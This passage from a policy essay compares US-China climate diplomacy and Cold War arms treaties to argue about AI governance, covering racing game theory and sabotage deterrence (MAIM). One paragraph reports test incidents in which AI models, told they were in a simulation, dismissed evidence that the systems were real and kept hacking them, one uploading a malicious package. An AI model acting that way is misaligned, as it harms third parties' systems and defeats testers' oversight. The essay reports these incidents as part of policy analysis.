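| Targets outside the treaty and not legally binding | Likely after Warsaw 2013, final in Paris 2015 | Mostly before |
| Duties that vary with "national circumstances" | Lima 2014 and Paris 2015 | After |
| One reporting system, with flexibility for those who need it | Paris 2015 | After |
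| Voluntary finance from countries outside the rich group | Paris 2015 | After |
| Five-year cycle of review and new pledges | Paris 2015 | After |
| Efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C | Paris 2015 | After |

The first four rows list the features people usually have in mind when they call Paris a new kind of treaty, and governments had largely settled them by the end of 2013. The Senate influenced the American proposals behind these features much more than any deal with Beijing did.

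Of the later features, only the language on differentiation comes directly from the 2014 announcement. Differentiation was a serious obstacle, as the arguments at Lima showed, so the announcement contributed more than one row in a table suggests. The provisions on reporting and finance draw more on the presidents' second statement, in September 2015. CSIS's *Key Takeaways from Today's U.S.-China Climate Announcement* described that statement as an attempt to identify "landing zones", or compromises that both sides might accept, for the most contentious issues. The second statement might never have happened without the first, so the 2014 announcement may deserve some indirect credit for these provisions too. The features in the last two rows came mainly from the EU and the High Ambition Coalition.

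The order of events does not fully settle how much the announcement explains. Governments had already agreed at Durban and Warsaw on what to negotiate, but before Copenhagen they had also agreed on a deadline, which they missed. Agreeing on a design did not guarantee a signed treaty, and Stern's argument is about whether governments believed they would get one.

### A cause, a necessary condition or an accelerator

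The announcement was one cause of the Paris Agreement. It supplied a compromise on one of the hardest questions and showed that China could accept it. It also publicly committed both presidents to a successful conference, which gave each a stronger reason not to obstruct it.

The announcement was clearly not sufficient to produce the Paris Agreement, since the two countries' earlier agreement in Copenhagen had not been enough. It did better than the Copenhagen agreement partly because it joined a UN process that already had a mandate, a deadline and an accepted design.

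It is harder to say whether the announcement was necessary, and writers on the subject often confuse this with whether American and Chinese participation was necessary. Their participation probably was necessary for any agreement worth having. Milkoreit suggests that China, the EU, India, Russia and Japan could form a k-group without the United States, but the emissions shares given in the article add up to only 50%, short of the 55% threshold. Schreurs thinks the treaty would not have existed unless all three of the largest emitters had signalled that they were ready to act. But both arguments are about participation, and the United States and China could have taken part without a joint announcement. Both countries were due to submit pledges in 2015. China had domestic reasons to limit its emissions, and the United States was already promoting the treaty design that governments eventually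 adopted.

The evidence best supports the view that the announcement sped up progress toward the Paris Agreement. Without it, other governments would have waited until the end of March 2015 for the American target and until the end of June for the Chinese one. They would have gone to Lima without a formula on differentiation that the United States and China had both approved, and might have carried that dispute into the last days in Paris. The Paris conference could still have succeeded, but it would have had less time for other issues. A late quarrel between the two largest emitters had already helped to ruin the 2009 Copenhagen summit.

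In *Making the Paris agreement*, Allan, Roger and colleagues (2023) sensibly separate background, intermediate and proximate conditions and ask how they combined, instead of looking for a single cause. Cheaper solar power would be a background condition, the Durban mandate an intermediate one, and French management of the talks close to a proximate one. The announcement falls somewhere between the Durban mandate and French management, and it could have its effect only because the earlier conditions were in place.

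Better evidence could change this judgment. Chinese government papers from 2014 would be the most valuable, especially any that show whether the leadership planned to publish a peak year in 2015 regardless of what Obama did. If it had no such plan, the case that the announcement was necessary would be much stronger. Records of the Like-Minded Developing Countries' private meetings at Lima could show whether China persuaded its allies to accept the new wording or they would have accepted it from anyone. Cabinet papers from countries such as Australia, Singapore and India could show whether ministers changed their targets after 12 November 2014.

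Some of the negotiators have given their own accounts. A book on the Paris talks, in which Chasek covers the historical background, has chapters on the EU, the United States, the Like-Minded Developing Countries and the High Ambition Coalition. Participants tend to remember their own side's work as decisive, so such accounts are most useful where rivals agree about who moved first.

Forecasts could test Stern's claim about confidence more directly. Hovi and Skodvin describe three attempts to predict the outcome of Paris, one based on experts' judgments and two on formal models, all published several weeks before the conference. By then the announcement had been public for a year. Similar forecasts made in October 2014 and repeated that December would show how far it raised expectations of a deal.

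## Other agreements that began between two powers

The 2014 announcement probably brought the Paris Agreement forward, but one success proves little about what two powers can usually achieve. The United States and China also agreed on refrigerants and tariffs before a larger group of countries did. The United States and the Soviet Union did the same with weapons treaties during the Cold War. These cases vary a good deal in how long the wider agreement took, how much other countries changed it, and whether it needed the bilateral step.

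### Refrigerants, 2013 to 2016

Obama and Xi agreed at Sunnylands on 8 June 2013 to work through the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to phase down HFCs. The treaty already dealt with the industries concerned because HFCs, which do not destroy ozone, had replaced chemicals that do. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a global phase-down could prevent emissions equivalent to about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

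The presidents went further that September, calling for an "open-ended contact group", a negotiating group that any country in the protocol could join (The White House, *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*, 2013). It would discuss money for developing countries, the safety of substitutes and an amendment to the treaty. Durwood Zaelke, head of the environmental group IGSD, had already said in June that the deal made a phase-down "all but inevitable".

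The amendment took another three years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) records that the parties failed to agree on it at their 2013 meeting and argued for years over whether to form even a contact group. They set one up in Dubai in November 2015, more than two years after Obama and Xi had asked for one, and gave themselves until the end of 2016 to negotiate an amendment.

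The idea of using the ozone treaty was also older than the bilateral deal. Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed it in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made their own proposal. According to IGSD (2016), the long-standing opponents included India, Brazil, Argentina, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The 54 countries of the African group joined the supporters in 2015.

Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on the morning of 15 October 2016. Much of the bargaining in the final week was about dates. A developing country's cuts start from its consumption in a set of baseline years, so a country whose consumption is growing gains from a later baseline. India had asked for a baseline of 2028–30 and a freeze on consumption in 2031, according to a comparison by the Shakti Foundation. The protocol's technical panel estimated that India's proposed schedule for developing countries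 would avoid 26 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, compared with 76 billion under the North American proposal.

On the final day, John Kerry met India's environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, twice. The United States then accepted a separate schedule, according to Dialogue Earth's *Coolants that warm earth on way out finally*. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states would freeze their HFC consumption in 2028, and China and most other developing countries in 2024. China had wanted 2025 or 2026. IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs* reports that very hot countries received an exemption. Russia and four other former Soviet republics had to make smaller cuts in the early years.

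The 2013 understanding contained none of these dates. Some form of it was probably still necessary, because China was by far the largest producer and consumer of HFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Historic global deal to cut super-pollutant HFC gases* (2016). But once China had agreed in principle, India became the country that mattered most, and the United States had to make a second bargain.

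### Technology tariffs, 2014 to 2015

On 11 November 2014, the day before the climate announcement, Obama told the APEC summit in Beijing that the United States and China had settled a dispute over technology tariffs. The dispute concerned the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, under which some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had abolished tariffs on computers and similar goods. Talks on adding newer products had begun in 2012 and stopped in November 2013. By the time of the Beijing deal, the talks involved 54 participants accounting for about 90% of the trade in question, according to the White House's *Supporting Economic Growth at Home and Abroad by Eliminating Trade Barriers*.

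China had caused much of the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* notes that China had tried to exclude a broad range of goods to protect industries such as semiconductors. The talks could not restart until China changed its position, so this is one of the clearest cases of a wider agreement that depended on a bilateral deal.

Smith (2014), in *U.S., China put on rare show of unity over carbon emissions*, reported that people expected a WTO agreement by the end of that year. The talks resumed in Geneva in December but broke down after eight days. According to press reports summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2014), China wanted everyone to accept the terms it had worked out with the Americans, which left out liquid-crystal displays. South Korea, a large producer, insisted on including them. Raja (2014), in *WTO members fail to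 reach deal on ITA expansion*, adds that Taiwan reportedly sided with South Korea.

On the day the talks failed, the American ambassador to the WTO called the bilateral deal the "pillar" of any wider one (Punke, 2014, *Statement by WTO Ambassador Michael Punke on the Information Technology Agreement Expansion*). He said that several members had come a long way towards accepting 99% of it but needed small adjustments. Similarly, a deal between the United States and India had just ended a deadlock over another set of WTO agreements, but other members accepted it only after significant changes for the poorest countries, the African group and Argentina.

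China eventually stopped insisting that its list was final. In July 2015, the EU and China agreed to exclude goods of roughly equal value. South Korea stopped asking China for further tariff cuts, and in return the EU and the United States let it keep tariffs on certain medical devices. Taiwan also had leverage, because the agreement would take effect only if its members accounted for 90% of world trade in the products, and Taiwan alone accounted for 7% (Fefer, 2015, *Expansion of WTO Information Technology Agreement Targets December Conclusion*).

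The participants concluded the agreement in Nairobi on 16 December 2015. It covered 201 products worth $1.3 trillion a year, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* (2016). The Congressional Research Service reports that Turkey, a member of the original agreement, stayed out. The tariff and climate deals, made a day apart in Beijing, had led to wider agreements four days apart. Each set of negotiators was working towards a conference already planned for December 2015, which may explain the timing better than anything the two presidents did.

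### The Sunnylands Statement and COP28, 2023

In the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*, Kerry and Xie (2023), the US and Chinese climate envoys, tried to repeat the approach of 2014 and 2015. They published it on 14 November 2023, about two weeks before COP28 opened in Dubai. The Paris Agreement requires a review of collective progress, called the "global stocktake", every five years. The two countries wanted the decision from the first stocktake to send signals on renewable energy and on coal, oil and gas, and to encourage 2035 targets that covered all greenhouse gases. They also supported the G20's goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030.

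COP28 adopted its decision on 13 December, four weeks after the statement. According to Wang and Bland's *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, Kerry and Xie got some of their language into it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *COP28* lists a call to help triple renewable capacity among the decision's new elements. But that goal had come from the G20, and China refused to sign a separate pledge promoting it at the conference, though it did not object when the goal appeared in the decision.

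The conference nearly failed over the long-term future of fossil fuels, which the statement had left out. The EU and the small island states insisted on phasing them out, while Saudi Arabia and the African group rejected language that strong, according to edie's *New overnight draft updates wording on fossil fuels and adaptation*. The Third World Network, which follows the talks for developing countries, describes two days and nights of shuttle diplomacy by the conference's Emirati presidency. The presidency and the quarrelling blocs did more than Kerry and Xie to produce the final call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels".

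Li Shuo (2023), in *Three Observations on China at COP28*, gives a reason why the two countries had less influence than in 2015. China's emissions were close to their peak and its economy was slowing, so it resembled India and other developing countries less than before. Terms that the United States considered modest and China could accept might still be too demanding for many of those countries. Negotiators could therefore infer less from an agreement with China about what the rest of the developing world would accept.

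In the statement, the two countries also committed to helping develop a legally binding treaty on plastic pollution, but they did not describe its terms. UN negotiating sessions in December 2024 and August 2025 both ended without a treaty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1967 to 1968

The US–Soviet cases matter most to people who doubt that military rivals can lead others to an agreement. In the 1960s the two superpowers co-chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva whose eighteen members included eight countries that belonged to neither alliance. Governments had discussed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since Ireland proposed limits in the late 1950s, but the superpowers could not agree on what NATO would be allowed to do.

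The United States had been considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO members would own jointly. The Soviet Union refused any treaty that permitted this, largely because it feared West German access to nuclear weapons. By the summer of 1966, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered the fleet dead and thought a deal was possible, according to a declassified history by the agency.

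Fisher, the agency's deputy director, then discussed a short draft with the Soviet negotiator Roshchin "on a personal basis". *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a former Soviet diplomat, quotes Fisher's instructions to explain that neither man's opinion would commit his government. Confidential talks in New York that autumn produced what ACDA calls "the real breakthrough". The United States gave up joint ownership of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped trying to prevent NATO's members from consulting one another about nuclear defence.

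On 24 August 1967 the two governments gave the committee identical drafts, as Johnson (1967) announced in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*. The two sides still disagreed about inspections, so they left Article III blank for the committee to discuss, according to Nonpro Archive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023).

Countries without nuclear weapons used the following months to improve their side of the bargain. The drafts of 1967 mentioned disarmament, regional nuclear-free zones and peaceful nuclear explosions only in the preamble. The revised draft of January 1968 gave each its own article:

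- Article V promised other countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Britain and Canada had warned in 1966 that a simple ban on such devices would seem unfair.
- Article VI required all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Timerbaev believes that countries without nuclear weapons would otherwise have refused to renounce them.
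- Article VII protected the right to create regional nuclear-free zones. Mexico had asked for this in 1966, when American officials saw no need for it.

They also replaced the treaty's unlimited duration with an initial term of 25 years, and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers were still making changes on 31 May 1968, when the treaty was already before the UN General Assembly, and added a reference to "effective measures in the direction of nuclear disarmament".

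Other requests failed. In 1966, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin offered to ban nuclear attacks on countries with no nuclear weapons on their territory. Most non-aligned countries liked the idea, but the United States opposed it, and the treaty contains no such ban. Canada at first wanted inspections for all parties, but the final treaty requires them only in countries without nuclear weapons. ACDA also says that American diplomats stopped India from circulating a rival draft that would have applied inspections to everyone and required nuclear disarmament. So other countries could amend the superpowers' text, but only within limits that the superpowers largely set.

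The disarmament committee in Geneva could endorse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only if its members were unanimous, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The superpowers planned to get around this by reporting the draft to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In June 1968 four countries voted against the treaty and 21 abstained, including France, India, Brazil and Argentina, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Even within the Soviet bloc, Romania resisted a joint statement on the draft, as papers at the Wilson Center show. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July, ten months after the two superpowers submitted identical drafts.

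The treaty was weak at first. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, according to Bunk, a history website. But according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as fifteen countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons, and only five more did so. The Archive adds that it is debatable how much the treaty contributed to this.

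The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did reduce proliferation, and that it needed both pressure and consent. The superpowers worked together to coerce some states, but they could do so only because most others complied willingly in exchange for benefits. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a discussion published by ISSF, gives more weight to fear of West Germany and to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. On either account, the superpowers had means of pressure in 1968 that Obama and Xi did not use in 2014.

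### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1971 to 1972

The superpowers used the same method for biological weapons and finished faster. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. In November 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty in March 1971, and on 5 August the two countries submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee, which had expanded by then.

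Many neutral and non-aligned countries worried that a treaty on biological weapons would remove the pressure to ban chemical ones. They obtained a firmer promise of further negotiations, although a chemical treaty took another twenty years. The General Assembly approved the biological convention in December 1971, four months after the identical drafts, and countries began signing it in April 1972. Although the superpowers did not invent the idea, the convention could not have bound the Soviet Union if it had not changed its position.

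Their compromise also weakened the treaty. Britain's draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. The convention instead sends complaints to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto, and it provides for no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging to the treaty, and how other countries learned of the programme from defectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

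Wasil and colleagues link the treaty's failure to detect the programme to its reliance on countries' own reports. The United States later rejected one proposal to add verification, partly to protect companies' confidential information. A draft that suits two powers may leave out checks that would constrain them, and other countries may find it hard to add those checks afterwards.

### Joint texts that failed

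The clearest failure was a joint proposal by the United States and the European Union. In August 2003, four weeks before trade ministers met in Cancún, Mexico, the two proposed an outline for cutting farm subsidies and tariffs. They hoped to end a deadlock in the Doha Round, a set of WTO negotiations that had started in 2001. The outline gave formulas for the cuts but no figures, and critics thought it let both keep too much of their own farm subsidies. A week later, about twenty developing countries, led by Brazil and India and including China, replied with a rival text that demanded deeper cuts from rich countries.

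The Cancún meeting ended without an agreement. Ministers broke off talks over another issue, whether to start negotiating rules on subjects such as foreign investment, so the farm text was only part of the cause. But the WTO did not return to the farm text. In 2004 members accepted a new outline on agriculture, which the United States and the EU had prepared with Brazil, India and Australia.

The same two powers had succeeded a decade earlier. In November 1992 they settled a dispute over farm subsidies at Blair House in Washington, and the previous world trade talks, the Uruguay Round, concluded thirteen months later. By 2003 Brazil and India were better organised and China had joined the WTO, so a deal between the United States and the EU now left out too many of the countries that could oppose it.

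In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The disarmament committee in Geneva, which needed consensus, discussed the subject for years without producing a treaty. Most governments did not consider these weapons an urgent danger, and Sweden wanted to add a ban on attacks on nuclear power stations. The two countries with the most relevant technology had agreed, and other governments had a forum in which to amend the text, but the ban offered those governments little they wanted.

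### What separates the successes from the failures

The table gives the time from the bilateral text to the adoption of a wider agreement or, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to its signing.

| Bilateral text | What the two settled | Forum | Time | What others changed or wanted | Was the bilateral step needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, HFCs, 2013 | Phase-down through the ozone treaty | Montreal Protocol | 3 years 4 months | Later dates for India and others; exemption for hot countries | Probably |
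| US–China, technology tariffs, 2014 | List of products | WTO | 13 months | Products on the list; tariffs South Korea could keep | Yes |
| US–China, Sunnylands, 2023 | Aims for the stocktake | COP28 | 4 weeks | Added the call to move away from fossil fuels | Helpful, probably not needed |
| US–Soviet, nuclear weapons, 1967 | Ban on transfers; inspections left blank | Geneva committee, then UN | 10 months | Articles on disarmament, zones and peaceful explosions | Yes |
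| US–Soviet, biological weapons, 1971 | Nearly complete treaty without inspections | Geneva committee, then UN | 4 months | Firmer promise of talks on chemical weapons | Yes, to include the Soviet Union |
| US–Soviet, radiological weapons, 1979 | Main elements of a ban | Geneva committee | No treaty | Wanted to ban attacks on nuclear power stations | Not enough |
| US–EU, farm trade, 2003 | Outline of subsidy and tariff cuts | WTO | Not adopted | Demanded deeper cuts by rich countries | Not enough |

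Every success in the table had an open forum that was already working on the subject. Obama and Xi could use an existing body for HFCs, as the superpowers could for nuclear weapons. The two failures also had a forum, however, so having one was not enough. The forum's voting rules also mattered. The superpowers could take the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the General Assembly and leave unwilling states outside, and the tariff agreement needed members accounting for 90% of trade, but the Doha Round required the consent of every WTO member.

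Other countries also needed to be able to change the text. The tariff talks are the clearest example because the participants stayed almost the same. The talks failed in December 2014, when China would not go beyond its list, and succeeded after it accepted changes in 2015. The Copenhagen Accord had a similar problem.

Other countries also needed to gain something by joining. Developing countries can get help from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund to pay for phasing down HFCs, and countries that renounced nuclear weapons received promises about technology and disarmament. The farm text, by contrast, offered developing countries less than they thought they could win by refusing it. Some of these benefits required little of the powers that granted them. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, obliges the nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline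 for disarming.

Finally, the two powers must account for enough of the problem. How much is enough depends on the subject and can change over time, as the contrast between 1992 and 2003 suggests. It can also change during a negotiation, as when India became decisive on HFCs, and South Korea on tariffs, after China changed its position. Both initial bilateral deals succeeded partly because the United States was willing to make further deals with whoever objected next.

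These four conditions come from the few cases they are supposed to explain, so they are bound to fit those cases fairly well. The cases are also mostly successes, because people who study the origins of a treaty start with one that exists and work backwards, while a joint draft that nobody adopted leaves little behind except conference records. A high success rate among these cases is therefore little evidence that joint drafts usually succeed.

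A fair sample would start with all the bilateral texts and trace what became of each. For the Cold War, this could mean every joint or identical draft that the superpowers submitted in Geneva. Besides the three in the table, they submitted one on seabed weapons in 1969 and one on the military use of environmental change in 1975. Both became treaties, which makes four successes out of five. But the superpowers submitted a draft only when they had already agreed on it. In 1974 they promised to consider a joint initiative on chemical weapons, but years of bilateral talks never produced a common draft. Counting such attempts would lower the success rate.

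For the United States and China, the sample would cover every joint statement that supported a particular international negotiation, including the passage on plastics in the Sunnylands Statement. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a wider agreement and how many years to allow for it, because the HFC case would count as a failure after three years but a success after four.

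They would also need to compare these cases with negotiations in which no two powers went first, since some of those succeed too. In 1997, more than 120 countries signed a treaty banning landmines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Without that comparison, even a complete list of bilateral texts could show only how often a wider agreement followed, not how often it would have come anyway.

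## Security stakes and mutual vulnerability

During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other, and in 2014 the United States and China both expected to suffer from a warming climate. Critics of the climate comparison, such as Chris McGuire, doubt that AI puts the two countries in a similar position. They see AI as a contest for power in which each government worries more about losing than about a shared danger. If they are right, an agreement to limit AI would require a sacrifice that the 2014 announcement did not.

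### Three kinds of exposure

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from a Chinese power station warms the United States as much as a tonne from an American one. Emissions therefore harm every country, including the one that produces them, and no government can aim the harm at a rival. Cooperation is still difficult because a country gets the whole benefit of burning its own coal but bears only part of the damage.

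Nuclear deterrence depends on mutual vulnerability, in which each side can gravely harm the other on purpose and neither can protect itself alone. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so a large army or economy gives much less protection than it once did. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. The country has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

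Exposure can also be one-sided, with the leader expecting to be safe whatever its rival does. An agreement would then limit the leader's freedom of action and add little to its security. The weaker country has reason to be afraid, but it may refuse limits that would make its weakness permanent. The United States was in the leader's position just after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy but meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused.

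AI could create shared harm, mutual vulnerability or one-sided exposure, depending on the danger. An engineered virus that spread around the world would harm both countries. AI-driven attacks on power grids would make the two countries mutually vulnerable if both could launch them and neither could stop them. If AI gave one country a decisive military lead, only the other would be exposed. The two governments might therefore reach an understanding on some dangers but not others.

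### Why the 2014 pledges needed little trust

The 2014 climate pledges largely matched what each government already wanted at home. Burning less coal would help China's leaders clear smog and move away from heavy industry, and Obama had already proposed his power-plant rules. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the final rules would prevent up to 3,600 premature deaths a year by 2030, mainly by reducing soot and smog.

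Each country would have kept these benefits even if the other had broken its promise. Chinese cities would still have had cleaner air if the United States had dropped its target. If China had let its emissions keep rising after 2030, American power companies would have spent money on cleaner plants without losing customers to Chinese power companies, since the two do not compete. American manufacturers that used a lot of electricity had more reason to worry.

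The two presidents needed some trust, since each used the other's promise to defend his own policy, but neither had to accept a weaker position relative to the other. Some promises on AI could be similar, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, which both governments already thought wise. A promise to slow the development of frontier AI would be harder, because a government that slowed down while its rival did not could fall behind in a technology it expects to decide military power.

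### A small model of racing and restraint

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, can help show when a promise is enough and when it is not. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth V and the other loses D. Each country that races adds a chance p of a disaster in which each country loses L. If both race, neither gets a lead, and the chance of disaster is about 2p.

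The table gives the result for one country when V = 10, D = 30 and p = 0.1, with two values for the loss from a disaster.

| What the two countries do | Formula | If L = 200 | If L = 50 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This country races alone | V − pL | −10 | 5 |
| This country holds back while the other races | −D − pL | −50 | −35 |
| Both race | −2pL | −40 | −10 |

If both countries are holding back, one that starts to race gains V but adds pL to its expected losses, so neither wants to start as long as pL is greater than V. If both are racing, one that stops removes pL from its expected losses but falls behind and loses D, so neither wants to stop as long as D is greater than pL.

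With L = 200, pL is 20, which lies between V and D, so both conditions hold. The result is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and otherwise prefers to race. Both do best when both hold back, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will. The minimum is (D − pL) / (D − V), which here is 50%. If the loss from a disaster were only 120, it would be 90%.

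With L = 50, pL is only 5, less than the value of a lead. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Confidence in the other side's restraint does not help, because a country that was certain of it would still race. The two countries would need something that changed the outcomes, such as inspections that catch a racer early, followed by a penalty.

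The 2014 pledges did not closely resemble either game, because cutting emissions brought benefits at home and a country lost little by cutting them alone. In the model, this means V and D are both below pL, so holding back is best whatever the other country does.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose L is 200 and the United States estimates p at 0.1, but China estimates it at 0.04. By China's estimate, racing wins a lead worth 10 and adds an expected loss of only 8, so China races. The United States prefers mutual restraint, but it would rather race than fall behind, so it races too.

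The two countries' estimates of p need not match. With these numbers, any two estimates between 0.05 and 0.15 still give an assurance game, though a country that puts p at 0.07 needs 80% confidence in its rival and one that puts it at 0.12 needs only 30%. Each country also has to know roughly what the other believes. Two governments that both put p at 0.1 would still race if each thought the other put it at 0.04. Expert talks in which the two sides compare their tests of AI models could therefore be useful even if they produced no promises.

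Real governments have more than two choices, and companies make many of the decisions. The model still shows which questions need evidence: how large a disaster both sides expect, how likely they think it is, and how much they believe a lead is worth.

### Dangers that neither country can keep out

People who think AI endangers both countries often start with the possibility that developers lose control of an advanced system. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries about AI risks. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards body told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. Four American senators warned that frontier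 AI might one day help to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not count those that dismissed them. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries acknowledge these risks, but it cannot show how common that view is or how much weight national leaders give it.

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in a September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued their tasks. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed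 that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents were far from catastrophic, and the models were carrying out hacking tasks that people had given them. They are better evidence of careless testing and reckless models than of AI escaping human control altogether. But the same mistake could let an American model into a Chinese hospital's network, or the reverse, and neither government can prevent both kinds of intrusion by supervising only its own companies.

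The two governments' interests seem closest on preventing terrorists and other small groups from misusing AI. Fearon observes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. Unlike states, individuals may not fear retaliation or the infection of their own people. Fearon compares the situation with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realised that both would gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

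GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans in May for a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the Chinese participants also worry about AI and biological weapons. He said the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

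Preventing a danger that two countries share can burden one more than the other. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so strict limits on release would burden them more than they would American companies that keep their models private. Fearon also expects controls to be difficult because open access to the same biological knowledge has enormous benefits for medicine.

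### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that even the country leading in AI would not be safe. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, might quickly invent weapons no rival could match. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Because either outcome could endanger their survival, the rivals would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

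Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotaging a rival's AI project would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. The clearest reason to sabotage a project would be that it used a huge number of AI systems to design the next generation without human help. A rival could begin with mild interference and escalate only if the project continued.

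In the model, the threat of sabotage lowers V, because a country that races alone can no longer count on keeping its lead. The threat would also turn one-sided exposure into mutual vulnerability. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and disable the other's projects. Better protection could make the arrangement more dangerous because, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

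In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that threats of sabotage would stop countries from pursuing AI projects. They argued that a country that gave up its project under threat would lose the same thing as one whose project was sabotaged, so it might as well take the chance. They also feared that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early.

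Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, because AI will probably improve through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both being ready to strike first.

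Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, but they blame the danger on the race itself. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine. They also deny that a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test where that threshold is. A country that raced despite the threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

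The two camps disagree most sharply about how heavily to protect those data centres. The same defences could reassure one government and alarm the other. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as preparation for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to harden and disperse its AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and to promise formally not to attack China's.

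Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims and puts a rough probability on each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

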